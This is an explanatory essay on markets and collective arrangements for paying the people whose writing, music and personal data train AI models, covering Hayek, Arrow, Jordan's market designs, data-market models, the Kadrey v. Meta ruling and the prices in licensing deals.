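# Markets, Prices and Collective Alternatives for Sharing the Value of AI Built on Everyone's Data

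## Why AI depends on everyone's data, and what prices are for

Large AI models produce text, images, sound or program code. Companies build them by running software over very large collections of existing material, a process called training. Most of this material comes from people who made it for other purposes: novelists, reporters, programmers answering one another's questions, volunteers correcting an encyclopedia. The companies then sell the use of the models and expect to earn a great deal. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama language models, estimated that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years. The figure appears in an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a suit that thirteen authors brought over the use of their books.

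People disagree about how to share the value of AI with those whose data it is built on. Some proposals rely on markets, in which owners of useful material license it for a price or charge AI systems for access to a website. Others rely on collective arrangements, in which contributors negotiate as a group, a public authority sets the payment, or a fund holds shares in AI companies on everyone's behalf. The two approaches can also work together. The case for markets rests on a roughly eighty-year-old argument about what prices do.

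### What a price does

For 25 years before 1945, economists had argued over whether a planning board could run an economy sensibly without market prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind holds all the relevant facts. If one did, he conceded, finding the best use for every resource would be a problem of pure logic. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week, and a manager knows of an idle machine. Such facts do not reach a central board in usable form, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and circumstances change before the board has worked out its orders.

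Hayek uses tin as an example. Suppose someone finds a profitable new use for tin, or a source of supply shuts down, and its price rises. Firms that use tin do not need to know which happened, or where, because the higher price is reason enough to use less or switch to another material. Demand for that material then rises, its users economise too, and the adjustment spreads to its own substitutes and to products made from any of these materials. Tens of thousands of people change what they do, in the right direction and without an order from anyone, though perhaps only a handful know the original cause. They are responding to a price signal. A price signal is information about how scarce or how wanted something is, which people can act on without knowing why it changed.

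Hayek admitted that these adjustments are probably never perfect, and that they work less well when prices are slow to move. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, also notes that the mechanism presupposes competition and property rights. Someone must own the tin and be able to withhold it, and no single buyer may dictate the terms. The argument explains how tin gets to where people want it most. It does not show that miners receive a fair income, nor did Hayek intend it to, and this limit matters a good deal when the commodity is text rather than metal.

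Other institutions also summarize what people know, as prices do. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups markets with bureaucracies, elections and large AI models as social technologies, which gather and condense what many people know so that those people can act together. A price condenses the state of an industry into a number, official statistics condense a population into categories, and a language model condenses a huge body of writing into statistical patterns from which it can generate more. These summaries are useful because they leave out detail, but they can leave out details that matter. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building up. In markets, the standard example is pollution. A factory's carbon emissions harm other people, but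 the price of its goods may not reflect that harm. A carbon tax can add the missing information to the price, but a state has to levy it.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi stress that the losses fall unevenly. Making a statistical model do well on average makes it do worse in rare situations, and so for small groups who seldom appear in its data. Markets and bureaucracies can likewise look monstrous to the people they harm. The 2025 paper's wider thesis, that large models are not intelligent agents in the making, is open to dispute, but the comparison with markets does not depend on it.

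### A model made by a crowd

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, by the computer scientist Michael Jordan (2025), describes a language model as a "collectivist" artifact. Whoever uses one is implicitly dealing with a vast number of people who supplied facts, opinions, turns of phrase and creative works, even though it looks like a single conversational partner. Where their contributions agree, the model can form a useful abstraction from them. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers whom companies pay to rate the model's answers.

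In training, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes it, the software takes a passage, removes a word, predicts the missing word and adjusts the model based on the result, then repeats this billions or trillions of times with other passages. The training data limits what the model can produce. If the Golden Gate Bridge were the only bridge in an image model's training data, a request for a bridge would probably produce an orange-red suspension bridge. Developers therefore want varied data as well as large amounts of it. About two-thirds of the data for the first two versions of Llama came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia, a code-sharing site, a repository of scientific papers, a network of question-and-answer sites and two collections of books.

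A model's abilities depend on contributions from very many people, but removing almost any one person's contribution would hardly change the model. This condition is called collective data dependence, and it causes most of the difficulties with paying for data.

Similar questions came up with search engines, but Jordan notes that those who wrote the pages got readers in return. A language model answers the question itself, so readers have less reason to visit the source, and writers begin to lose the visibility they received in exchange for free material. Jordan's proposal for markets built around learning systems is one response. How far any market can pay writers for their material depends on what kind of commodity data is.

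### An awkward commodity

Any number of firms can use the same labelled images or driving records at once without leaving less for the others. Economists call such a good nonrival, and *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from this property of data. By contrast, a kilogram of rice eaten by one household cannot feed another, and an accountant cannot spend the same hour on two sets of books. If factories and forklifts were nonrival, every car worker in the country could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

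A stripped-down version of their model shows where the gain comes from. A firm's output is Y = D^η L, where L is its labour, D is the data it can use, and η is a positive number that measures how much data matters. Doubling labour alone doubles output. Doubling labour and data together multiplies output by 2^(1+η), which is more than two. Each unit that customers consume generates one piece of data, and the data available to a firm is

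D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y.

Here N is the number of firms, x is the share of its own data that a firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Each additional firm adds to the data that all firms learn from, unless x̃ is zero, in which case each firm learns only from its own customers and N has no effect.

Who owns the data makes a large difference. Firms that own it may hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to displace them. Consumers who own it will weigh the loss of privacy and sell it to every interested firm, which in the model's simulations comes close to the best attainable outcome over a broad range of assumptions. Software that detects skin cancer, for example, would improve if competing developers could all learn from every hospital's images instead of one network's. This is a strong argument for giving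 individuals property rights in their data, but it has two limits. The model assumes that consumers cannot commit themselves to selling to a single firm. It also treats data as a by-product, like the record of a mile driven, and so leaves out the years of effort that go into work such as a novel.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is about that effort. If copying costs nothing, the efficient price for existing information is zero, because any higher price turns away somebody who could have used it at no cost to anyone. But at a price of zero, nobody earns anything by producing new information. Patents and similar rights let producers charge for information, but to the extent that this succeeds in rewarding them, people use the information less than they should. Arrow remarked that an ideal socialist economy would separate the inventor's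 reward entirely from any charge to users. A public fund could do something similar in a market economy.

Arrow also described what economists now call his information paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth before having it, and no longer needs to pay after getting it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, find the problem especially acute for datasets. Inspecting a dataset, unlike inspecting a machine, can give the buyer a perfect copy. Sellers therefore have no credible way to show that their data is good, and buyers struggle to tell good data from bad. Inspection also does not remove uncertainty about the data's legal status.

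Meta's early dealings with books followed this pattern closely. By the court's account, in October 2022 the company downloaded Library Genesis, an online collection that offers books for free whether or not they are in copyright, to find out whether training on them had any value. If it did, Meta planned to license those works or similar ones, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In spring 2023, having failed to obtain any, Meta decided to train on the copies it had downloaded for this test. It then confirmed that the collection held most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it, and abandoned its licensing efforts.

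Arrow acknowledged that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep control over the use of information after disclosing it, and copyright is supposed to give them that control. The parties in *Kadrey* were litigating how far copyright reaches into AI training. The judge wrote that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, but ruled for Meta on this claim because the thirteen authors who sued had made the wrong argument and presented almost no evidence for the right one.

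Leppälä argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that the paradox is less deep than it looks, because a buyer can know beforehand whether a piece of information is relevant. The real doubt, on this view, is whether the seller can obtain the information and will disclose it reliably. The argument is persuasive for AI data, at least in bulk. Meta knew that it wanted books without having to read any particular novel. Its expert witness explained that books are "long but consistent", which helps a model keep track of long passages, and they are also mostly well written. A buyer can judge a class of works in this way far more easily than a single work. But as Arrow foresaw, a buyer who knows only the class will offer an average price for it. That price is too high for the dull works and too low for the exceptional ones.

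### Three sources

Even if every buyer could safely inspect all the data, another difficulty would remain. A dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has, since one source can often replace another. A small example with invented numbers shows the consequences.

An AI company can train a model on three data sources. A and B are near-duplicates, such as two archives of news reports on the same events. C is unique, such as a set of repair manuals found nowhere else. The value of the resulting model, in arbitrary units, is as follows.

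| Sources used in training | Value of the model |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, or both | 60 |
| C alone | 30 |
| C with A, with B, or with both | 90 |

The marginal value of a contribution is the value lost by removing it while all the others stay. With all three sources, the model is worth 90. If A is removed, B still covers the news, so the value stays at 90 and A's marginal value is zero. The same is true of B. Removing C lowers the value to 60, so C's marginal value is 30. The three marginal values therefore add up to 30, a third of what the model is worth. The other 60 is lost only if A and B are both removed, which lowers the value from 90 to 30.

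Bargaining follows the same pattern. If A asks for 20, the company can turn to B, who will accept 19. A can then offer 18, and since another copy costs nothing to supply, the price can fall to zero. More buyers would not help A, because A and B can each supply every buyer and would undercut each other every time. C has no substitute and can hold out for anything up to 30. If A and B appoint one negotiator with the power to withhold both archives, the company will pay anything less than 60 for the same data, because it would lose 60 without it.

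But the alliance is fragile. If the negotiator asks for 40, to be split evenly, B can leave and sell alone for 30, which is 10 more than B's half. The company then saves 10 and A gets nothing. Economists would call the harm to A a data externality, an effect of one person's data on other people, because B's archive replaces what A could have sold. If there were a thousand near-duplicate archives instead of two, 999 owners could refuse to sell and the company would lose nothing as long as the last one sold. A group of contributors has power only if it includes nearly everyone whose data could replace its members' data and can hold its members to a common position.

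A price of zero for A is a good guide to whether the company should make any effort to obtain a second archive of the same events, but a bad guide to whether anyone should keep reporting the news, since 60 is lost if both archives respond by closing. Tin does not have this problem. A tonne used in one furnace is unavailable to the others, so a second mine's tin still fetches a price.

Real sources overlap only in part, and nobody knows their values this exactly, but the pattern is recognised. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats it as well established that a single work in a massive training collection often has a marginal value close to zero, and concludes that the unit of trade is frequently the whole collection or a category within it. It also explores whether software agents could bargain over access on behalf of owners, which might make many small deals affordable,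 but concedes that such bargaining may be weakest where the data is vast, scattered and replaceable. Cheaper bargaining does little for owners if buyers can use other data instead.

The evidence in *Kadrey* fits too. One Meta employee called books the best resources the team could think of. All thirteen authors were open to licensing, but no company had ever asked any of them for a licence to train on a book. Meta (2025) argued in its brief that no market for licensing the plaintiffs' books for training existed or was likely to form. The employee and the lawyers may both have been right, because books can be very valuable as a class even if no single book is essential.

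Better measurement would help only to a limited extent. Paying contributors by how much their data improved the model requires deciding whether to count each contribution alone or together with others, and measurement cannot settle that choice. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even reliable valuation methods would leave the imbalance of power in place. They could make contributions easier to compare, but if AI companies can do without licences, even publishers may have little to bargain with. Farrell and colleagues see this as a sharper form of an old conflict between writers and distributors, who need each other even though distributors profit from cheap information and writers from cheap distribution. A few companies now own the models that process nearly all of that information.

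Originality may not protect a seller, even though C comes off best in the example. The example divides the value of sources that already exist, whereas *Market Design for AI* (2026) models what creators will choose to produce when they face one AI firm with substantial monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to pay less than a competitive market would. In the model, strict intellectual property rights lead creators to put less effort into good work than would be best for society, and the shortfall is greatest among the most original creators. The result is a growing mass of similar content. The paper calls this the "originality penalty". The finding is theoretical and doesn't come from observed markets, but it counts against the idea that a strict property right for each creator would be enough.

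### What the choice between market and state leaves open

Much of the argument over remedies is about whether to give every owner a firm right and let them sell, or to let the companies use the material and leave the state to regulate them and redistribute the gains. Hayek argued for markets on the grounds that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions. After examining the difficulties of selling information, Arrow saw "a strong case for centralized decision making". American copyright law presents the choice as what *Market Design for AI* calls a binary: either the AI company needs permission from each owner, or fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without permission, protects it completely.

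The judge in *Kadrey* reasoned that when fair use fails, the usual consequence is a payment rather than a halt, and that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. That may be right, but Meta's negotiations show that a legal right to payment does not ensure there is anyone who can negotiate it. Individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation existed to license those rights collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights held them only by region. Some ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price.

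There are other routes besides these two. The non-profit RadicalxChange's *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* treats collective bargaining as a separate path, alongside state power and open-source models that anyone can run. Hayek also described a halfway house, in which planning is handed over to organised industries. He equated this with monopoly and observed that few people like it when they see it. His warning also applies to any alliance of A and B. Sellers who can withhold 60 can also ask too much, and then useful material goes unused even though sharing it would have cost nothing.

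Under any mix of market and state, someone has to decide who may refuse a use of the data, who negotiates, how to set the payment, and who owns and controls the resulting model. A right of refusal may be worth nothing to one person acting alone but a great deal to people who use it together, so it matters whether individuals hold it, an organisation holds it for them, or nobody does. The negotiator may be a publisher or platform whose interests differ from the writers'. Haggling, a formula or a public body's ruling can set the payment, and each draws on different knowledge. Even a generous payment leaves the model's owner free to decide whom it serves and on what terms.

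Three collective arrangements deal with different parts of this. In collective bargaining, small and medium-sized producers of information appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies over pay and terms, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. A data trust places rights over data with trustees, who owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people the data comes from or the people they hold it for. Co-ownership gives contributors, or a whole population through a public fund, a share in the model or in the company behind it. Only co-ownership concerns who owns the model itself, and people whose shares carry no vote receive money but have no say over what the model is for.

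## Michael Jordan's proposal for markets built around learning systems

Jordan begins with the people who supply the data. His paper, published in July 2025 and revised that December, compares AI systems to markets rather than to search engines or personal secretaries, because many people and machines contribute to them, learn from them and want something in return. Markets of a kind already exist all over the internet, but many fail to reward creators or to treat data as an economic good. Jordan attributes this partly to design, since, except in advertising, hardly anyone thought much about the terms of online trade. He proposes building those terms into learning systems from the start.

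### What more data cannot reveal

Jordan rejects the idea that a system with enough data about everyone could skip the bargaining and work out directly who should get what. He argues that more data does little when somebody has a reason to hide the answer. Asking more voters helps a pollster whose sample is too small. But the owner of a dataset may know that half of it is copied or wrong, and a buyer can't get the owner to admit this by studying a million other datasets.

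Economists handle this with a contract, a menu of options from which the better-informed party picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer has a test which bad datasets pass one time in twenty. The buyer asks each seller to stake 1 and pays 20 if the data passes. A seller who knows the data is bad can expect 20 × 1/20 = 1, which only returns the stake. A seller whose data would pass four times in five can expect 16. Jordan reports a theorem, from work with Stephen Bates and two others, that such a menu cannot be gamed exactly when, for every option, the average payout on a bad product is no more than the stake. Statisticians call the ratio of payout to stake an e-value.

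If a neutral party runs the test, stakes of this kind would ease Arrow's paradox, because buyers could judge unseen data by whether the seller is willing to risk money on it. The stakes would not help the owner of an excellent dataset that duplicates what the buyer already has.

Large models do not remove the need for local knowledge either. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is accurate overall. But Jordan and several co-authors found that, for certain questions about proteins on which laboratories have few measurements, relying on its predictions could give margins of error too narrow to include the true value. A laboratory with its own measurements can correct such estimates. A supplier who knows that clients can check a model's results also has less reason to skew the model in its own favour.

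Jordan adds that ordinary markets accommodate people who want different things and let buyers plan around goods they can count on finding. Markets also create new occupations as needed. For data, these might include auditors, brokers, aggregators and insurers, and regulators could intervene through their work. These features matter more now that the old exchange of free material for traffic is failing. Jordan gives two examples of what a deliberately designed market could look like.

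### Musicians, listeners and brands

On an ordinary streaming service, musicians upload songs, listeners play them, and the platform collects the money from subscriptions or advertising. Jordan thinks the platform has little incentive to share this money with the musicians and a strong incentive to replace them with generative AI. The software that recommends songs doesn't change these incentives, because it doesn't handle payments.

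In Jordan's design, trained models match songs to brands as well as to listeners. Brands need music for their products and advertising, and they want songs that suit their image and appeal to their target customers. When a brand needs a song, the system supplies one, and the artist earns a payment at that moment. The system then measures how the audience reacts. Other brands can see the reaction, and one that wants to reach the same audience has a reason to approach the artist directly.

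UnitedMasters, a music company, uses this design. Jordan, who sits on its board and advised it on the market, reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that the NBA, Bose and State Farm are among the brands using their music. He counts it as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs, but he does not say how many of the musicians have placed a song with a brand or what the typical musician earned from it.

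Even if most of them do well, the design depends on identifying each use of a work, which AI training doesn't allow. A brand picks one recording, plays it in one campaign and can see how it affected sales. Retrieval is similar, because a system fetches a particular work to answer a user's question. In training, the work goes into building the model along with millions of others, and the model doesn't later play that one song, so a market that pays per use has no individual uses to count.

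### Selling data with noise in it

The other design concerns personal data and has a full mathematical model. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a user, several platforms and a data buyer. Its running example of a platform is Mastercard, which handles people's payments and sells information about them to advertisers. The user gains no new service from that sale and loses some privacy, so a platform may have to promise to add random noise to the data.

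The platforms move first. Each decides whether to serve the user at all, and how much noise to add to anything it sells. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. Everyone looks ahead to the later moves. If the user joins n platforms and each sells the data, the payoffs are:

- User: n/2 − αI
- Each platform: 1/2 + p − c
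- Buyer: βI − the sum of the prices

Each service is worth 1/2 to the user, and the platform gains the same amount from providing it. I is the information that reaches the buyer, measured by how much it reduces the error in the buyer's guesses about the user. α is the weight the user puts on privacy, and β is the value of information to the buyer. A platform charges p and spends c on serving the user.

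When α = 4 and β = 1, a single platform adds just enough noise to keep the user from leaving. This happens at I = 1/8, where the privacy loss of 4 × 1/8 equals the service's value of 1/2. The platform charges the buyer 1/8, the full value of the information. If a second platform with equally informative data enters, the user gets two services worth 1 together, but more information leaks, until I = 1/4 and the privacy loss again cancels the gain. Because the two datasets overlap, either one alone would still provide the buyer with 1/7, so each platform can charge only the marginal value of its data, 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.11. The buyer pays about 0.21 in total for information worth 0.25.

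Adding platforms therefore helps the buyer but not the user, and Fallah and colleagues prove this for any number of platforms. The proof assumes that the user cares enough about privacy, and it excludes a middle range of β in which the model may have no stable outcome. If the user had any net gain, some platform could cut its noise slightly, charge the buyer more and still keep the user. Total gains rise with the number of platforms, but they go to the platforms and the buyer. In his later paper, Jordan expects users to shop around for privacy, which gives platforms a reason to offer it. In the model, however, platforms offer only enough privacy to keep the user from leaving.

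To see what a regulator could do, suppose that one of the two platforms spends 0.40 on serving the user and the other spends 0.55. The service itself brings in 0.50, so only the lower-cost platform can cover its costs without selling data. The model's formulas give the following results, where the minimum noise is set at the highest level at which the higher-cost platform still covers its costs.

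| Rule | Platforms that stay | Value of services | Privacy loss | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ban on all data sales | Cheap one only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same minimum noise for both | Both | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Ban for the cheap platform, minimum noise for the costly one | Both | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If both platforms had low costs, a ban would be best, because both would stay and the user would keep the whole value of their services. A ban is also best when the buyer values the data little, since high-cost platforms then stay away under any rule. Otherwise the split rule is better. Fallah and colleagues cite research on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which found that new app entry fell by half after the law took effect. That fits their worry about small firms. But a regulator applying the split rule would have to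 know each platform's costs, and a low-cost platform would have good reason to pose as a high-cost one. More data would not solve this problem, for the reason Jordan gives.

### When the neighbours sell

The model has a single user, who represents a whole segment of the population. Fallah and colleagues leave to later work the case where one user's data reveals something about another. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that this kind of data externality can cause a market to harm the people who sell their data in it.

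Imagine a platform that wants to predict something about each of two people, such as how much they will spend next year. Each person's data is an imperfect guide to the answer, and the correlation between the two answers is ρ. A unit of information is worth 1 to the platform, and losing it costs the person v. If only one of them sells, the price has to be v/2 to make up for the lost privacy. If both sell, the platform pays each of them

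p = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)).

If the two people's data are uncorrelated, the platform still pays each of them v/2. With a correlation of 0.9, it pays each 0.22v, or 0.44v for both people's data, which is less than the 0.5v it would pay for one person's alone. The price falls because once one person has sold, the platform already knows a good deal about the other, who gives up little more by selling too.

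When v is 2, each person values privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform, so no data should change hands. Both people sell anyway. Each receives 0.44 and loses privacy worth 1.25, while the platform gains 0.37. Together, the three are 1.25 worse off than they would be without the market.

At the same price, however, both refusing would also be stable. They sell in the model because it assumes that the platform can steer them to the outcome it prefers. If they had agreed to hold out, the platform would have had to pay 1 to the first person to give in and 0.44 to the second. The total of 1.44 is more than the 1.25 that the information is worth to the platform. This agreement is harder to break than the alliance of near-duplicate news archives, because a person who sells loses some privacy, whereas an archive loses nothing by supplying another copy.

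The data market works efficiently if the data of the people who care most about privacy is uncorrelated with anyone else's. But when it is correlated with the data of people who sell readily, the market can do so much harm that closing it would raise total welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. They propose a mediator who would transform each person's data before passing it on, removing whatever it reveals about others.

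Only part of this carries over to AI training. Prices fall for the same reason, as they did for the two news archives, but this does not necessarily mean there is too much sharing, because a novelist may be glad to have a book in the training data if the pay is right. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp 2026) finds that a competitive economy in which firms produce and trade data is efficient in the long run, even though data is nonrival and arises as a by-product of sales. Users often exchange data for apps, which the model treats as barter. But when firms use data to take customers from one another, each firm ignores the harm to its rivals, and the economy produces too much data. Jordan's markets would therefore need rules about what buyers may do with data, as well as a way of pricing it.

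### Could data replace prices?

All of this assumes that a market is worth repairing, which Brennan-Marquez and Susser question in *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* (2022). They argue that the defence of prices conflates calculating who should get what with getting people to supply the facts. Computers can take over the calculation. The economist Oskar Lange described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age as early as 1965, and Chile's Allende government began building Cybersyn, a computer network for planning, before the 1973 coup ended the project.

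Getting the facts is harder, because a planner needs people to keep reporting, accurately and promptly, what they want and what they can make. Brennan-Marquez and Susser examine a scheme by the economist Daniel Saros, in which consumers register their needs in a general catalogue and workers' councils list their products. Saros offers discounts for accurate forecasts to encourage honest entries, which brings back something very like a market. A planner could also gather the facts through surveillance. In a thought experiment by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, a machine detects that someone is physically active, phones their parents, watches romantic comedies and reads about climate regulation, and sends that person a Prius without asking.

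Hayek's followers reply that no amount of computing can solve the problem. Brennan-Marquez and Susser quote the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who argues that without a market people have no incentive to reveal what they know "or even to create new information". Surveillance weakens the claim about revealing information, since companies can infer many preferences that nobody has stated. It does much less to weaken the claim about creating information, because although clicks may show that readers want news of a flood, somebody still has to go there and report on it, and AI companies depend on that kind of material.

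AI itself poses a more recent challenge. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind had to stay with the person on the spot because, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* notes, it is tacit and hard to state as general rules. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can write such knowledge down and process far more of it, and that both changes favour central control. Goldfarb's published comment on the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes how headquarters can then use what an organisation's local managers know without leaving the decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely in line with this.

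Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument weakens Hayek's case against the planner, but a larger firm still buys and sells at market prices. It also needs new knowledge to write down, and they warn that centralisation can discourage people from investing in their own skills. Prices face a similar problem. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) argues that as AI spreads through finance, market prices may summarise public records better but reveal less of what investors have found out for themselves. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, but argues that even a benign version would have economic and political drawbacks.

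In *Rule by Data*, Pistor (2020) doubts that the large technology companies have left much of a market. They collect data without any real exchange beyond a click on "agree". They sell clients the power to predict behaviour, and because each use of the data is different and there are few sellers, clients cannot learn a going price from repeated deals. The clients use those predictions to steer their own customers. Pistor thinks property rights for individuals would not help much, because each person's data would fetch "only a pittance". Pistor also expects consumers to gain little from more competition between data companies, and Fallah and colleagues prove this in their model.

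This is a persuasive account of personal data, and it gives reason to doubt that Jordan's second design would enrich users. It applies less well to creative work. Copyright gives writers and musicians at least a disputed claim over their work, which shoppers do not have over their browsing records, and someone has to write a novel before a company can collect it. Brennan-Marquez and Susser are much more sceptical of markets in food, housing and health care, but they see a particular case for keeping markets in books, music and films. What people read and listen to reveals a great deal about them, and a market can distribute these works without anyone having to know everything about everyone.

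### Who bargains for the contributors

Jordan's list of new occupations includes brokers and aggregators, but the paper does not say whom they would work for. In the music market, the company that signs the musicians also runs the system that matches them with brands. In the data market, the user can join a platform or stay away, but has no say in the noise or the price. In the two-person example, this arrangement leaves each person 0.81 worse off when they act separately, a loss that a simple agreement to refuse would have prevented.

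Neither design provides a way to divide a payment among the millions of people whose work trained a single model, deals with work that companies have already used, or gives contributors a say in what the model is for. An organisation that bargained on behalf of creators could take up all three issues, but someone would have to found it and persuade enough people to join. Jordan expects the new markets to organise themselves mainly from the bottom up, which is much easier for a handful of AI companies than for millions of contributors who have never met.

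## The prices paid so far in licensing deals and the Anthropic book settlement

Jordan expects markets for data to grow from the bottom up, and one has been growing for several years without much design. AI companies license news archives, photo libraries and academic journals, mostly under unpublished contracts. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) gathers 73 deals from press reports, company announcements and public filings. The earliest is a 2016 agreement between Moorfields, a London eye hospital, and Google's DeepMind laboratory, and the latest are from 2025. News accounts for 26 deals, images for 16, academic publishing for 15, and user material such as posts and recordings for 14. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the buyer in 24.

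No price is public for 57 of the 73 entries in Jia and colleagues' list. Of the other 16, one is a price per book and the remaining 15 add up to $677.3 million. That total is rough, because they used the bottom of any reported range and added yearly fees to sums that cover several years. Google's $60 million a year for posts from the discussion site Reddit counts as $60 million, while OpenAI's five-year contract with News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, counts as $250 million. Reddit's deal is worth more per year. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, such as Getty Images' case against the image-model developer Stability AI. Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large, English-language and American contracts.

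The clearest pattern is that few deals share revenue with the people who made the data. At most six do, and only one of those has a public figure, $2,500 a book from the publisher HarperCollins. Two of the six, by the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, who decide whether to pass any of it on to reporters.

Jia and colleagues blame three faults in the market. When people copy data, the records of its source and terms of use tend to get lost. An audit they cite found licence information missing from over 70% of the more than 1,800 datasets it covered. Bargaining power is unequal, because a platform negotiates for its whole collection, while its contributors have already given it sweeping rights by clicking "agree" on its terms. Prices are mostly lump sums, which do not rise if the model is very profitable or the company trains another one on the same material.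 Each fault makes the others worse. A writer whose name is no longer attached to the data has little to bargain with and accepts a single payment, and then has no financial reason to keep the records in order.

Better software could fix the record-keeping and better contracts could fix the problems with lump-sum payments, but neither would give the owner of a replaceable archive more bargaining power. Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace that uses small test models to estimate how much a dataset would help with a given task, and in which contributors form temporary unions around that task. They concede that a race to the bottom among contributors of easily replaced data remains an open problem.

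### Who counts as paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that direct payment was more common. In their list of 24 major deals, seven (29%) pay the original creator, compared with 8% for revenue sharing in the larger survey. Most of the gap comes from definitions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count any payment to a creator, including a flat fee, and they include purchases that AI companies made directly from musicians and video makers. One of the seven is the Anthropic book settlement, which compensates authors for an alleged wrong. They also describe the other 17 deals as rewarding only intermediaries, but they mark only about half of these as a plain "no" in their table. The rest are unclear or partial cases, or hardly involve creators, like Salesforce's purchase of the data-software company Informatica for about $8 billion. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the people behind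 the data get paid.

The two lists differ on one fact. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record that journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* receive 25% of its AI revenue, which they won through union pressure. Jia and colleagues include OpenAI's deal with *Le Monde* but list no revenue share. A share agreed between a newspaper and its journalists is easy to miss when looking at the newspaper's contract with the AI company.

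The smaller list is more useful for prices. These are some of the clearer ones.

| Material and buyer | Price | Paid to creators? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books from HarperCollins, Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a title | Half |
| Independent musicians' tracks, European music-AI firms (2024) | €0.30 to €2 a track | Yes |
| Unpublished footage from YouTube creators, AI companies (2025) | $1 to $4 a minute | Yes |
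| About 200 million Freepik stock images, AI companies (2024) | 2 to 4 cents an image | No |
| News Corp archive and articles, OpenAI (2024) | Over $250 million for five years | No |
| Reddit posts, Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | No |
| *New York Times* articles and recipes, Amazon (2025) | $20 to $25 million a year | No |

Where creators do get paid, the buyer usually could not get the material or the rights to it without them. Video makers who have never published their footage hold the only copy. Authors, as Meta discovered, often hold the right to license their books for AI training, so a publisher needs their agreement. Companies pay well for material that does not exist yet for the same reason. Mercor, a firm that finds specialists, paid by the hour, to produce new training data for AI laboratories, had annualized revenue of $450 million in 2025, two-thirds of the total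 Jia and colleagues could add up for 15 deals.

Free collections such as Common Crawl also hold prices down, because buyers can always use them instead. The headline sums include non-cash payments, such as the credits for using OpenAI's models that make up part of News Corp's $250 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a newsroom that builds its tools on those models will find it expensive to switch suppliers.

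The new 2025 licences on their list are smaller than News Corp's. Apart from Amazon's deal with the *New York Times*, which covers article summaries by the Alexa assistant as well as training, the largest is with CuriosityStream, a documentary service that earns $20 to $30 million a year from AI companies, about a quarter of its revenue. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which employs crowds of workers to label data, but this bought a share in a business, so the price depends on Scale's staff, customers and prospects as well as on any data.

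### Reddit and its volunteers

In February 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for a continuing feed of its users' posts, to use in search and AI training. The contract is not exclusive, and OpenAI signed its own that year for an undisclosed sum. According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit shared none of its licensing income with the volunteers who wrote the posts.

They also write that Reddit had "banked" $203 million from data licences by early 2024. It almost certainly had not received that much. The Google contract was new that February, and at $60 million a year it would take more than three years to bring in $203 million. Unless Reddit had earlier licences far larger than Google's, the figure must be the total value of multi-year contracts, most of it not yet paid.

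Reddit is in a similar position to the negotiator who could withhold both news archives, because it controls an enormous number of posts, hardly any of which matters alone. It has solved the problem of getting contributors to act together, but nothing obliges it to share the proceeds with them. A user who disapproves can stop posting, but this will have no noticeable effect on Reddit or Google.

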